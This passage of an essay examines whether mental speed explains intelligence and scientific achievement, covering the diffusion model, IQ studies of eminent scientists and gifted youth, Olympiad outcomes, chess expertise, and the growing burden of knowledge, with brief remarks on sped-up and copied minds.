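An average reaction time doesn't show why somebody was quick. The diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, separates the possible reasons. Suppose that a person has to judge whether a screen shows more or fewer than fifty asterisks. According to the model:

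1. The person takes in the picture, which uses up some time before any deciding begins.
2. A running total of evidence starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for each answer. If it starts nearer to one of them, the person is biased towards that answer.
3. Evidence pushes the total towards the correct boundary at an average rate v, the drift rate, while random noise knocks it back and forth.
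4. Once the total reaches a boundary, the person settles on that answer and presses the key. Occasionally the noise carries the total to the wrong boundary, and the person makes a mistake.

Let a be the distance between the boundaries, and suppose that the total starts halfway between them and that the noise has a variance of 1 per second. Then

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × (e^(va) − 1) / (e^(va) + 1)

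Someone with a drift rate of 2 and boundaries 1.5 apart decides in 0.34 seconds on average and is right 95% of the time. Doubling the drift rate, which means taking in evidence better, cuts the average decision time to about 0.19 seconds and raises accuracy to 99.8%. Moving the boundaries to 1 apart, which means settling for less evidence, also cuts the time to about 0.19 seconds but lowers accuracy to 88%. Decision time alone therefore can't distinguish the two changes.

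*Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* (Schubert and Frischkorn, 2020) cites correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 between drift rate and intelligence, well above those for raw reaction times. The distance between the boundaries depends largely on the task and has no consistent relation to intelligence.

The drift rate, which psychologists often call a measure of processing speed, measures only progress towards the correct answer. Someone who quickly takes in a great deal of information, most of it irrelevant, has a low drift rate. These correlations are therefore weaker evidence that intelligence is speed than the term "processing speed" makes them seem.

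Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026), in *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*, separated speed from efficiency using a related model, in which each of two answers has its own running total of evidence and the first total to reach a threshold determines the response. The average of the rates at which the two totals grow measures speed, or how fast a person accumulates evidence of any kind. The difference between the rates measures efficiency, or how well the person picks out the evidence that matters. Across about 1,070 young adults, more than 9,000 children and 226 people tested online, the drift rate correlated with efficiency at 0.59 to 0.89, and with speed at only 0.14 to 0.35.

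The adults and children had also taken a battery of cognitive tests. Efficiency explained about 20% of the variance in their overall scores, while speed explained less than 1%. The 20% figure comes from a task that itself required working memory, because people had to remember the picture before last. In an easier version, efficiency explained 15% of the variance among the children and 5% among the adults, and speed still explained almost nothing. This suggests that the part of quickness that correlates with intelligence is mostly skill at telling relevant evidence from irrelevant, which is closer to a gain in quality than to a gain in serial speed.

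### Whether speed causes intelligence

Jensen thought speed was a cause of g. As *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* summarises the theory, harder thinking depends on elementary operations such as taking in a stimulus and retrieving something from memory, so people who perform these operations faster do better on all kinds of test.

Timothy Salthouse proposed a more specific explanation for why reasoning declines in old age. *Time for a Systems Biological Approach to Cognitive Aging?* describes its two mechanisms. In the first, people who process information slowly spend so long on the early steps of a task that they run out of time for the later ones. In the second, they have forgotten the results of the early steps by the time they need them. The second mechanism matters more for science because it would let speed affect which problems a person can solve even without a deadline.

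Some evidence supports a causal chain from processing speed to reasoning. Schubert and Frischkorn describe studies that followed children over several years, in which the condition of the brain's nerve fibres predicted changes in processing speed, which predicted changes in working memory and then in reasoning. However, training people to be faster at one task doesn't make them better at tasks they haven't practised. In *Processing speed and executive attention as causes of intelligence*, Mashburn, Barnett and Engle (2023) consider a rival explanation, based on the control of attention, alongside the one based on speed.

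The direct way to test whether processing speed causes intelligence is to make people faster and see whether their intelligence test scores rise. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this in *Faster, but not smarter*, a double-blind study in which each of 47 participants received both nicotine, through the skin, and a placebo. To check that nicotine made people faster, the researchers used a memory-scanning task, in which people see a few digits and then judge whether another digit was among them. Nicotine shortened both reaction times and the latency of the P3, an electrical brain response, but had no statistically significant effect on intelligence test scores. The researchers concluded that the results contradict theories in which speed causes intelligence, and suggested that structural features of the brain affect both.

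The experiment is less conclusive than its title suggests. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, reported p-values of 0.026 for reaction times, 0.010 for P3 latencies and 0.078 for test scores. The estimated effect accounted for 5% of the variance in test scores, not much less than the 8% for reaction times, so the results are some way from showing that there was no effect on scores. The causal theory might also predict only a small gain. If a correlation of −0.3 were entirely causal, speeding people up by half a standard deviation would raise their IQs by only about two points, which a study of 47 people could well miss.

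Earlier studies had found that smokers scored higher after a cigarette on Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. These results fit the causal theory better, but smokers usually know whether they have just had a cigarette, and those who haven't may do badly because of withdrawal. Nicotine also affects attention, so a clear rise in scores wouldn't prove that speed was responsible.

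### Slower on the hard problems

Reaction-time tasks are so easy that almost anyone would get them right given enough time. According to *On the Relationship between P3 Latency and Mental Ability*, as tasks get harder, ability is at first more closely related to speed, but beyond a certain point that relation weakens and ability is related to the number of errors instead.

Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, found that the relation between intelligence and speed can reverse on hard problems. They used data on 1,176 young adults who had taken an untimed test of 24 matrix puzzles, arranged from easy to hard. People with higher scores were faster at simple speed tests, as usual, and reached correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles, but they were slower on the other sixteen.

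High scorers get further through the test before it stops, which would raise their average time, but Schirner and colleagues corrected for this by comparing times puzzle by puzzle. Guessing is harder to rule out. Although they timed only correct answers, more of the low scorers' correct answers on the hardest puzzles would have been quick, lucky guesses, so some of the reversal may come from low scorers giving up early.

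To explain the result, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of 650 of the participants' brains. Each model had 379 regions, connected according to scans of that person's nerve fibres, and the researchers tuned the connections until the simulated activity matched the person's brain scans. They then attached a small decision circuit, in which two groups of neurons collect evidence for rival answers and suppress each other until one wins. When activity in the network was more synchronised and the input to the circuit was weaker, the circuit took longer to decide and made fewer mistakes. It was also better at holding something in memory despite distractions, which should help with puzzles that have to be broken into parts. With less synchrony, the circuit decided too early. Changing the synchrony is rather like moving the boundaries in the diffusion model.

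The evidence that real brains work this way is thin. Across individual participants, synchrony between brain regions had a correlation of only 0.13 with solution time, explaining less than 2% of the variance, and hardly correlated at all with general intelligence. The paper's much larger correlations come from averaging participants within groups, which cancels out most of the other differences between them. Schirner and colleagues also acknowledge that countless other mechanisms might fit the same data.

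### John von Neumann

The mathematician John von Neumann made major contributions to quantum physics, game theory and computing, but many of the stories about him concern his speed. Paul Halmos, his former assistant, collected some of them in *The Legend of John von Neumann* (1973) and warned that many can't be verified. In one, von Neumann beats an early electronic computer on a problem about powers of two. In another, a young scientist has spent ten minutes, an hour and half a day on three cases of a formula, and von Neumann does the first in his head in about a minute and the third in several minutes. Halmos witnessed a more modest example at a lecture, where von Neumann checked four possibilities in about two seconds, while listeners who knew the subject needed about ten.

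The best-known story about von Neumann's speed involves a puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The slow way to find how far the fly travels is to add up the legs of its journey, which are 12 miles, 2.4 miles, 0.48 miles and so on, each a fifth as long as the one before. The quick way is to notice that the cyclists meet after one hour, so the fly must have covered 15 miles. Von Neumann answered at once, and the disappointed questioner said that he must have heard the trick before. "What trick?" von Neumann replied. He had summed the series. If the story is true, his speed made up for the lack of a better representation, but only because the series is easy to sum. Like anyone else, he would have failed at a problem with 10^20 paths to search.

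Eugene Wigner, a Nobel-winning physicist who had known von Neumann since their schooldays, considered von Neumann's mind the quickest he had ever met. But in a passage of his memoirs on Goodreads' *The Recollections Of Eugene P. Wigner Quotes*, he calls Einstein's understanding deeper and his mind more original, and writes that von Neumann, for all his brilliance, "never produced anything so original" as relativity. In a passage quoted in *Comparing the Greatest 20th-Century Geniuses*, Wigner says Einstein was far slower at deriving mathematical identities.

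In an essay excerpted in MacTutor's *Paul Halmos's "popular" papers*, Halmos divides heroes into those who are like the rest of us "but very much more so" and those who seem to have "an extra-human spark". He puts von Neumann in the first group. Mark Kac similarly distinguished between ordinary geniuses and magicians.

The comparison between von Neumann and Einstein shows that the quicker of two great scientists need not be the more original, though relativity is a very high standard of originality and von Neumann's game theory was original too. The comparison leaves open how much von Neumann would have achieved if he had thought slowly.

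In his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the legends about von Neumann are inflated. One legend is that he could recite any book he had read. The main evidence is that he once recited the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* when a colleague tested him, but according to his biographer Norman Macrae, he had learned that passage by heart to improve his English. Hoel also stresses von Neumann's education, which included governesses, private tutors and, throughout his eight years at secondary school, regular lessons at home from a university mathematician.

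Hoel is less convincing when he disputes the claim that von Neumann could divide eight-digit numbers in his head at six. He traces it to a 2007 book whose author had probably misremembered Macrae's biography, but Halmos had already printed the same claim in 1973, as Hoel mentions in a footnote. The story is therefore older than the 2007 book, though no better documented. Hoel's debunking also does little to weaken the first-hand accounts from Wigner and Halmos, which don't depend on feats of memory or on what a six-year-old could do.

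Von Neumann's speed may have come partly from knowledge. Macrae, whom Hoel quotes, thought that von Neumann was no better than many other mathematicians at multiplying long numbers, but that he drew on a huge store of constants and equations. The writer Bill Benzon goes further and suggests in New Savanna's *A Tale of Two Geniuses* (2013) that most of von Neumann's and Richard Feynman's calculating skill was irrelevant to their genius. He points out that students who have learned to program can now grasp ideas that only a few people like them once could. That is a fair point about understanding the ideas, but the students didn't have to discover them.

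### A fast person and a sped-up mind

These studies and stories concern people who are faster than others, or slightly faster than usual. Nobody has run a whole human mind at several times its normal rate. Judging by the diffusion model, this would be quite different from having a high drift rate. If everything in a mind runs four times as fast, evidence and noise both arrive four times as fast, so accuracy stays the same. The person with a drift rate of 2 and boundaries 1.5 apart would decide in 0.085 seconds instead of 0.34, and would still be wrong 5% of the time. People with naturally high drift rates make fewer mistakes because their evidence is better relative to the noise, and speeding up the whole mind doesn't change that ratio.

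(Weigard and colleagues' finding that speed explains almost nothing doesn't settle the matter either. Their model measures speed relative to the variability in a person's rates, so a uniform speed-up would appear as lower thresholds and leave the speed measure unchanged.)

Forgetting would speed up too. Salthouse's second mechanism gives an advantage to people who think quickly and forget at the normal rate. If thoughts come four times as fast but also fade four times as fast, the result of an early step is just as likely to have gone by the time it is needed. (Notes on paper would last as long as ever.)

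A sped-up person would do better on any test with a time limit, such as Der and Deary's 65 questions in ten minutes. On an untimed test they would get the same score sooner, unless they used the spare time. In the diffusion model, if the person running at four times normal speed moved the boundaries far enough apart to take the original 0.34 seconds, their error rate would fall from 5% to about 2 in 100,000. But this works only if the evidence tends to favor the right answer. With a drift rate of zero, the person is guessing and will be right half the time however long they think. With a negative drift rate, thinking longer makes them more likely to choose the wrong answer.

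## Intelligence test scores and scientific eminence

Whether processing speed causes intelligence matters for science only if intelligence, as tests measure it, affects scientific achievement. Psychologists have studied whether it does in two ways. Some estimate the intelligence of scientists who are already eminent. Others test children and see what they have achieved a few decades later, which gives much better evidence.

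### Estimating and testing the eminent

In 1926 the psychologist Catharine Cox published estimated IQs for about 300 eminent historical figures, most of whom died before intelligence tests existed. According to the magazine Nautilus, she picked obvious adult geniuses and assessed their early IQs from their biographies. If a biography recorded that a child read Latin at six, for example, raters could compare that with the age at which ordinary children do something similar. The estimates averaged about 135 for childhood and 145 for early adulthood.

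Cox's estimates depend heavily on how much evidence survived. The physicist Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son who left school early and became a bookbinder's apprentice, got 105 for his childhood and 150 for his early adulthood. The 45-point difference probably reflects the fuller record of his later years rather than a real gain in intelligence. Cox knew that thin records lowered the estimates and tried to correct for it. But people also collect stories of a child's brilliance after the child has become famous, which biases the estimates upward. Her figures are therefore of little use for quantitative work.

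The psychologist Anne Roe had the advantage of living subjects. Around 1950 she gave specially prepared tests to 64 eminent American scientists, chosen with the help of senior people in their fields. Converted to IQs, their median scores were 166 on the verbal test, 137 on the spatial one and 154 on the mathematical one. The lowest scores on the three tests were 121, 123 and 128. (Roe didn't give the mathematical test to the physicists, for whom it was too easy.)

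The conversion to IQs was rough, and on a modern scale the average would be nearer 145 than 152, which is still far above the general population's. But Roe had no comparison group of ordinary scientists, so her results can't show whether the eminent ones scored higher than their colleagues. Some of the high average also reflects who got the chance to become a scientist, because schools and universities choose future scientists partly by exams that resemble IQ tests.

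### The two laureates Terman turned away

In the 1920s, Cox's colleague Lewis Terman began following more than 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs, mostly 140 or above. They did well in life, but none won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman had tested as boys and rejected, each won one, Shockley for the transistor and Alvarez for work in particle physics. According to Scientific American's *The Science of Genius*, Shockley's score was well below 140. Since the early 1990s, critics have cited these results as evidence against Terman's methods, IQ tests or both.

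Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman*, simulated Terman's selection process to see how surprising it was that he missed the future laureates. They assumed 168,000 candidates, imperfectly reliable tests and a real relationship between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. Even with that relationship, Terman was unlikely to select the laureates in the simulation, mainly because Nobel Prizes are so rare and his cutoff was so high.

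A simpler calculation gives the same answer. Terman's 1,528 subjects were about 0.9% of 168,000 candidates. If IQ had nothing to do with Nobel Prizes, the chance of missing both laureates would be 98%. If the selected children were thirty times as likely as the average candidate to win one, about 27% of future laureates would be among them, and the chance of missing both would still be 53%. Missing both is less than twice as likely in the first case as in the second, so it is only weak evidence that IQ doesn't matter.

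Terman's test also relied heavily on verbal reasoning, which may have led it to underrate two future physicists. Keating (1975) found that Terman's sample had fewer children with IQs just above 140, and more with IQs far above it, than a bell curve predicts. The sample was therefore not representative of children above that cutoff.

Early testing also exaggerates how exceptional a group will be as adults. Children who get extremely high scores are usually both bright and lucky on the day, so their later scores tend to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. A follow-up study of former pupils of Hunter College Elementary School, a New York school for children with very high IQs, found that they had good careers but no Nobel Prizes. Regression to the mean helps to explain this, and so does the rarity of the prize, since a group of a few hundred people would not be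 expected to include a winner.

### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, avoids some of these difficulties. Its researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance exam designed for students about to finish school. On a normal school test, children in the top 1% and the top 0.01% both get nearly everything right. The SAT was hard enough to separate their scores.

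Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, compiled the later achievements of three groups from the study. For each type of achievement, the table gives the proportion of each group with at least one.

| Ability at 12 or 13 | Average age when last surveyed | Doctorate | Peer-reviewed paper | National Science Foundation grant | National Institutes of Health grant | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
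| Top 1% | 53 | 24% | 21% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Top 0.5% | 48 | 31% | 32% | 3.8% | 3% | 12.6% |
| Top 0.01% | 38 | 44% | 24% | 6% | 3% | 15% |

About 2% of Americans have a doctorate and 1% have a patent. The top 1% are well ahead of that, and the top 0.01% are further ahead on most measures except publication, despite having had fifteen fewer years to collect papers and patents. Only 24% of the top 0.01% had published, possibly because they had had less time, but this can't be confirmed from the table.

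The three groups were also born at different times, and patents may have become easier to get. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes a comparison that is less affected by differences between the groups. It divides more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, into quarters by their SAT scores at 13. Twenty-five years later, the top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have doctorates, scientific publications and patents. About 13% of the top quarter had patents, compared with about 5% of the bottom quarter.

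*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* studied 1,586 of these young people, grouped by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Within each group, those with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow report similar results after accounting for the university's prestige, which suggests that high scorers don't do better just because good universities admit them.

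Another comparison gives an idea of how much information a single early test can carry. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, set 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% before age 13 against 586 graduate students at leading American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s the two groups had been about equally successful, for instance at getting good tenure-track jobs. The departments had chosen their students with years of grades, research and references to go on. (A tenure-track job is some way short of a scientific revolution, of course.)

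The balance between mathematical and verbal ability also matters in these data. Park (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, followed 2,409 of the participants and distinguished the level of their scores from the tilt, the maths score minus the verbal score. Level contributed to creative achievement in both science and literature, and tilt helped predict which of the two it would be in.

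Spatial scores improve predictions of what sort of work someone will do. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 participants who took spatial tests as teenagers, 160 of whom had a patent or a refereed publication by age 48. Maths and verbal scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the fields of those achievements, and adding spatial scores raised this to 18%. People who published in science and engineering tended to score well on all three. These results aren't evidence about how good someone's work will be.

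### Olympiad medallists and inventors

Patents and papers are common enough that a sample of thousands of people yields useful statistics, but most patents and papers are not exceptional. Mathematics provides a rare chance to study greater achievements. In the International Mathematical Olympiad, high-school students try to solve six hard problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. They looked at who earned a doctorate in mathematics, how much each person published, and who received the highest honours.

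Scores averaged 16 points, with a standard deviation of 11. Among people from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. One standard deviation therefore corresponds to about a third more publications and 60% more citations. The relative difference is larger for the highest honours. About 1% of the contestants later spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and 0.2% won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Based on the fitted lines, a student who scored one standard deviation above average had roughly twice the usual chance of speaking at the Congress and more than twice the usual chance of winning a Fields Medal.

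Agarwal and Gaule also found that Olympiad gold medallists who went on to a mathematics doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of top-ten mathematics doctoral programmes overall. The exact multiple is uncertain because there are so few Fields medallists, and the prize goes only to mathematicians under about forty, which favours people who start early. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that differences among very able people stop mattering.

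An Olympiad score isn't an IQ, though. Agarwal and Gaule call it talent, but they mean problem-solving capacity in the teenage years, whether it comes from innate ability or practice. A high score may itself help a student, by building confidence or getting them into a better university, but they could not test this directly. Contestants also know that every problem has a solution somebody can find in a few hours, whereas researchers may spend years on a question that turns out to have no good answer. Scores still predicted later research, and points on the harder problems predicted it better than points on the easier ones. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang argue in *Finding Young Einsteins* that medals in the science Olympiads are a strong signal too.

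The relationship with test scores looks weaker in whole populations. Agarwal and Gaule cite a study of Finnish men that found a statistically significant but fairly weak link between visuospatial scores on an army entrance exam and becoming an inventor. They also cite American research showing that maths scores at about age eight predict who will get a patent. In the same data, children of the richest 1% of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from below-median families. Richer children also tend to score higher, so the two advantages overlap, but the scores are not thought to explain the whole gap.

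### Whether extra IQ stops mattering at 120

The journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularised the view that a higher IQ stops bringing any measurable advantage "somewhere around 120". About one person in eleven scores 120 or more. Kell and Wai quote this view alongside a related but distinct claim by the psychologist Anders Ericsson and his co-author Robert Pool, that a higher IQ doesn't seem to help people who are already professional scientists.

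Gladwell's version is false for the achievements in the table. Everyone in it was in the top 1%, which starts at an IQ of about 135, and the rates still rose with higher scores. A rough check of the patent rates shows no sign of a plateau. The average person in the top 1% is about 2.7 standard deviations above the population mean, and the average person in the top 0.01% is about 4 above it. The patent rate rises from 1% in the general population to 5.4% in the top 1% and 15% in the top 0.01%, so it grows by a factor of 1.9 per standard deviation between the first two groups and 2.2 between the last two. I wouldn't read much into the second factor being bigger.

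Ericsson and Pool's version may accurately describe the correlation among scientists, but it doesn't show that IQ is unimportant to them. Height barely correlates with performance among professional basketball players, and Kell and Wai cite studies in which the correlation is sometimes negative. Short people are still at an enormous disadvantage in basketball, but hardly any of them are in the data because they never became professionals.

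Statisticians call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation between IQ and achievement in the whole population, and let u be the spread of IQs among scientists divided by the spread in the population. If selection is by IQ and the relationship is a straight line, the correlation among scientists is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose that r is 0.5 in the population and that scientists' IQs vary half as much as everyone else's. The correlation among scientists is then only 0.28, so IQ accounts for about 8% of the differences between them, compared with 25% in the population. Ten more points of IQ still bring the same average gain, but IQ explains less because scientists differ less in IQ, while their luck, energy and choice of problems vary as much as other people's.

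A correlation of 0.5 can also greatly affect who reaches the very top. If IQ and achievement both follow bell curves, someone with an IQ of 145 is nearly 600 times as likely as someone with an IQ of 100 to be among the top one in 10,000 achievers, and about six times as likely as someone with an IQ of 130. With a correlation of 0.3, the first figure falls to about thirty. At either correlation, more than 99% of people with an IQ of 145 won't be among them.

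Kell and Wai add that many studies of experts also miss the far right of the curve. More than 2,000 American students in the class of 2018 got a perfect SAT score, and the test can't rank them. A similar problem may explain the remark in Nautilus that intelligence did not determine which of Terman's subjects succeeded, since all of them had scored near the top of his test.

People who believe in a threshold often mention Richard Feynman, who is said to have scored about 124 on a test at school. Even if the figure is right, one school test can easily be off by ten points. If it was an ordinary test for schoolchildren, it also had few hard questions, so a very able child could lose many points through a couple of careless mistakes and have no way to make them up. Feynman later came near the top of the Putnam competition, an extremely hard mathematics contest for university students, which suggests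 that the school test missed something. His score is good evidence against using one school test to rule anybody out, but we can learn little from it about how much intelligence physics requires.

### Early stars and later ones

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) raises a different challenge. It reviewed data on more than 34,000 top adult performers in science, music, chess and sport, and found that top young performers and top adult performers are mostly different people. For example, the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later adult top ten were nearly 90% different.

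Early performance can still be an excellent predictor. Güllich and colleagues report that athletes who reach international junior championships have odds of reaching the senior ones 49 times as high as those of other athletes. Yet more than 70% of senior internationals did not reach the junior championships, because over 99% of young athletes don't. Terman missed future laureates for much the same reason.

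Some of the overlap figures also need careful interpretation. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of earners in their mid-30s are 99% different people. Because the second group is five times as large as the first, they would be 80% different even if every one of those children became a top earner. If test scores and pay were unrelated, the figure would be just over 99%. Test scores therefore seem to be a weak guide to high pay at that age, but pay is an odd way to measure scientific promise.

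Among the very best scientists, those who ended up highest had often started lower. Güllich and colleagues compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won, and found that the laureates' early work had less citation impact. In Germany, 45 science laureates were less likely than 307 winners of the top national award to have held a scholarship as students, and they took longer to become full professors. The laureates had also spent more time on other disciplines and on pursuits outside science. Güllich and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that people who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them.

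Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), objected that the negative relationship results mechanically from looking only at the elite. If a committee scores early reputation and best later discovery out of ten each, and nominates anyone whose total is at least 15, a nominee with a reputation of 5 must have made a discovery worth 10, while one with a reputation of 10 needs only a 5. Among nominees, a weaker start will then go with a better discovery, even if a strong start helps everybody.

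Güllich and colleagues had considered statistical artefacts and rejected them, partly because the relationship reverses instead of merely shrinking. Selection of the kind in this example can reverse it, but Nivard's objection depends on that kind of selection or something like it. If both quantities follow bell curves and people enter the sample purely for their peak performance, the relationship weakens but stays positive. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports the objection in general, using simulations and data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor, depending on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. Nobel nominations plausibly do depend on reputation as well as on the best discovery, so the laureates' slow starts are weak evidence that starting slowly helps.

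We can't learn much about IQ from any of this, because scholarships, early citations and quick promotion are not intelligence tests. The precocious youth and Olympiad studies also chose people by their early scores and then followed them forwards, so they avoid this problem.

### What the scores leave unexplained

Most people with extremely high test scores don't do exceptional science. In the top 0.01% group, 76% had not published a peer-reviewed paper by their late thirties. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell followed two of the study's groups for four decades in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*. They counted 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents, but only 4.1% of the participants had tenure at a major research university. Many had gone into law, business or medicine, so the low share partly reflects career choice rather than failure at science. Similarly,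 about 78% of the Olympiad contestants never earned a doctorate in mathematics.

Opportunity explains some of this. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer mathematical publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Those from low-income countries may have had worse universities, or more reason to choose a job that paid well.

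Scores are also a poor guide to the difference between a very good scientist and a great one. Arthur Jensen proposed that achievement is a product of ability, productivity and creativity. If he was right, an intelligence test measures only the first factor. Jensen gave the example of the mathematicians G. H. Hardy, a star student at Cambridge, and Srinivasa Ramanujan, who twice failed out of college in India and taught himself most of what he knew. Hardy once rated mathematicians' natural ability out of 100, giving himself 25 and Ramanujan 100. Both men would probably have scored near the ceiling of an ordinary IQ test.

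## Knowledge and the way a problem is represented

Intelligence tests require as little specialised knowledge as possible, but nobody does research without it. Even the self-taught Ramanujan spent years working through a book of several thousand theorems.

### What chess masters know

Psychologists have studied expert knowledge most closely in chess, where ratings give a good measure of skill. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked no further ahead, but the moves they considered were better. De Groot judged that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Fifteen minutes is 180 times as long, so an amateur who thought 180 times as fast would still have understood the position less well than Euwe.

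Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master didn't have a better memory in general. (One person at each level is a tiny sample, but the results agreed with de Groot's. Later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards.)

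Chase and Simon's explanation was that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Short-term memory has room for only about five items, but if each item is a group of four or five pieces, five items cover 20 pieces or more. A common estimate is that a master knows some 50,000 chunks, though not everyone accepts a number that high. A player who recognises a chunk also tends to remember which moves suit it.

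Bradbury (2001) suggested in *Intelligence scaling* that a problem too large to hold in mind is very difficult to solve. Chunking lets a person hold more of a problem in mind, but faster thinking doesn't. A sped-up chess amateur could still hold only about five items in mind, each a single piece or a pair.

### The ten-year rule

In another paper from 1973, Simon and Chase estimated that a high level of expertise takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours, of intense practice and study. If learning one pattern, or chunk, takes about eight seconds, as some models of memory assume, learning 50,000 of them takes only 111 hours. The rest of the time presumably goes on finding out which patterns matter, forgetting and relearning them, and working out how to respond.

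In 1993, the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues argued that expertise comes from deliberate practice, meaning repetitive, effortful exercises with immediate feedback, and that inherited differences matter only through motivation and general activity levels. Gobet's *The Role of Deliberate Practice in Expertise* describes data that fit this theory badly. Among 104 Argentinian chess players, those who became masters needed 11,053 hours of practice on average, but the fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608. Some players practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. After three years of serious play, future masters were also ahead of the players who stalled one level below, although they hadn't practised more.

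Practice accounted for 34% of the variance in the Argentinian chess players' ratings. A wider analysis, quoted in *Your Big Doubts About the 10,000 Hour Rule Are Well-Founded*, found 26% for games, 21% for music and less than 1% for professions. The figure for professions doesn't show that training is unnecessary. It is low partly because everyone in a profession has already trained for years, which narrows the differences between them, and partly because performance at work is hard to measure. *Deliberate practice*, a review of the chess studies, concludes that a lot of practice is necessary but not sufficient, and that becoming a master takes at least about 3,000 hours.

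The kind of practice may matter as well as the amount. Güllich and colleagues describe a study of 911 operas by 59 composers, in which an opera tended to be less successful the more operas its composer had already written in the same genre, but more successful the more the composer had written across all genres. They also report that scientists' hot streaks tended to follow several years of work in other fields. Selecting only the elite weakens their comparison of Nobel laureates with other scientists, but it is less clear that this objection applies to the operas.

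### The burden of knowledge

Broad knowledge is getting harder to acquire, a problem the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Scientists and inventors have to learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn. They can study for longer or specialize more narrowly, but narrow specialists need collaborators.

*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) found signs of all this in American patents. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The age figure is the least reliable, because Jones looked up birthdays on a public website and found only about a quarter of them. He also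 counted only people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, which may hide some of the delay.

Inventors don't start later in fields with more to learn. In 31 of 36 technological categories, the average first patent in this age range came at about 29. Team size varied much more, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones argues that this is because people choose their fields. They would avoid a field that required ten extra years of study for the same rewards, so training times even out, and inventors in fields with more to learn specialise more instead.

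If training takes longer and careers don't, less time remains for research. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2005) found that innovators are productive over a narrowing span of their lives. *AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026) quotes Einstein's 1932 complaint that knowledge had deepened enormously while "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". It also describes a study by Hill and colleagues in which researchers who moved further from their previous work had less impact with their next paper, a penalty that has grown since the 1970s. This seems to conflict with the benefits of breadth that Güllich and colleagues report, but a change of field may hurt the next paper and still help one written ten years later.

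### Copying a mind that is already trained

The burden exists because people can't easily transfer what they know. A retiring chemist can't simply hand over forty years of knowledge to a successor. But every copy of an uploaded chemist or a trained AI model starts with the original's knowledge, which is the advantage Hanson stressed.

The saving in time is smaller than one might expect. Somebody who trains until 30 and retires at 65 has 35 years for research, so replacing the 30 years of growing up and training with more research would less than double the total. The larger gain comes from what the original can afford to learn. In Jones's model,

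cost of education = (breadth × depth)^ε

where depth is the amount of knowledge underlying a field, breadth is the share of it that a person chooses to learn, and ε is a positive number. Each human innovator pays this cost separately, whereas n copies can share it. If ε is 2, a hundred copies could each have ten times the usual breadth for the usual cost per head.

Speed also helps with training. A mind running at a thousand times normal speed could do ten years of reading in under four days, but each new mind would have to repeat that reading.

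Copying minds doesn't combine what they know. If one copy studies immunology and another studies thermodynamics, neither knows both fields unless somebody finds a way to merge them. An uploaded brain might also run out of room for new knowledge. Large AI models have an advantage here because a single model trains on text from nearly every field. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) suggests that this could allow AI to overcome human creative limits, although a mind can hold two facts without noticing that they are related.

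### Solving as search

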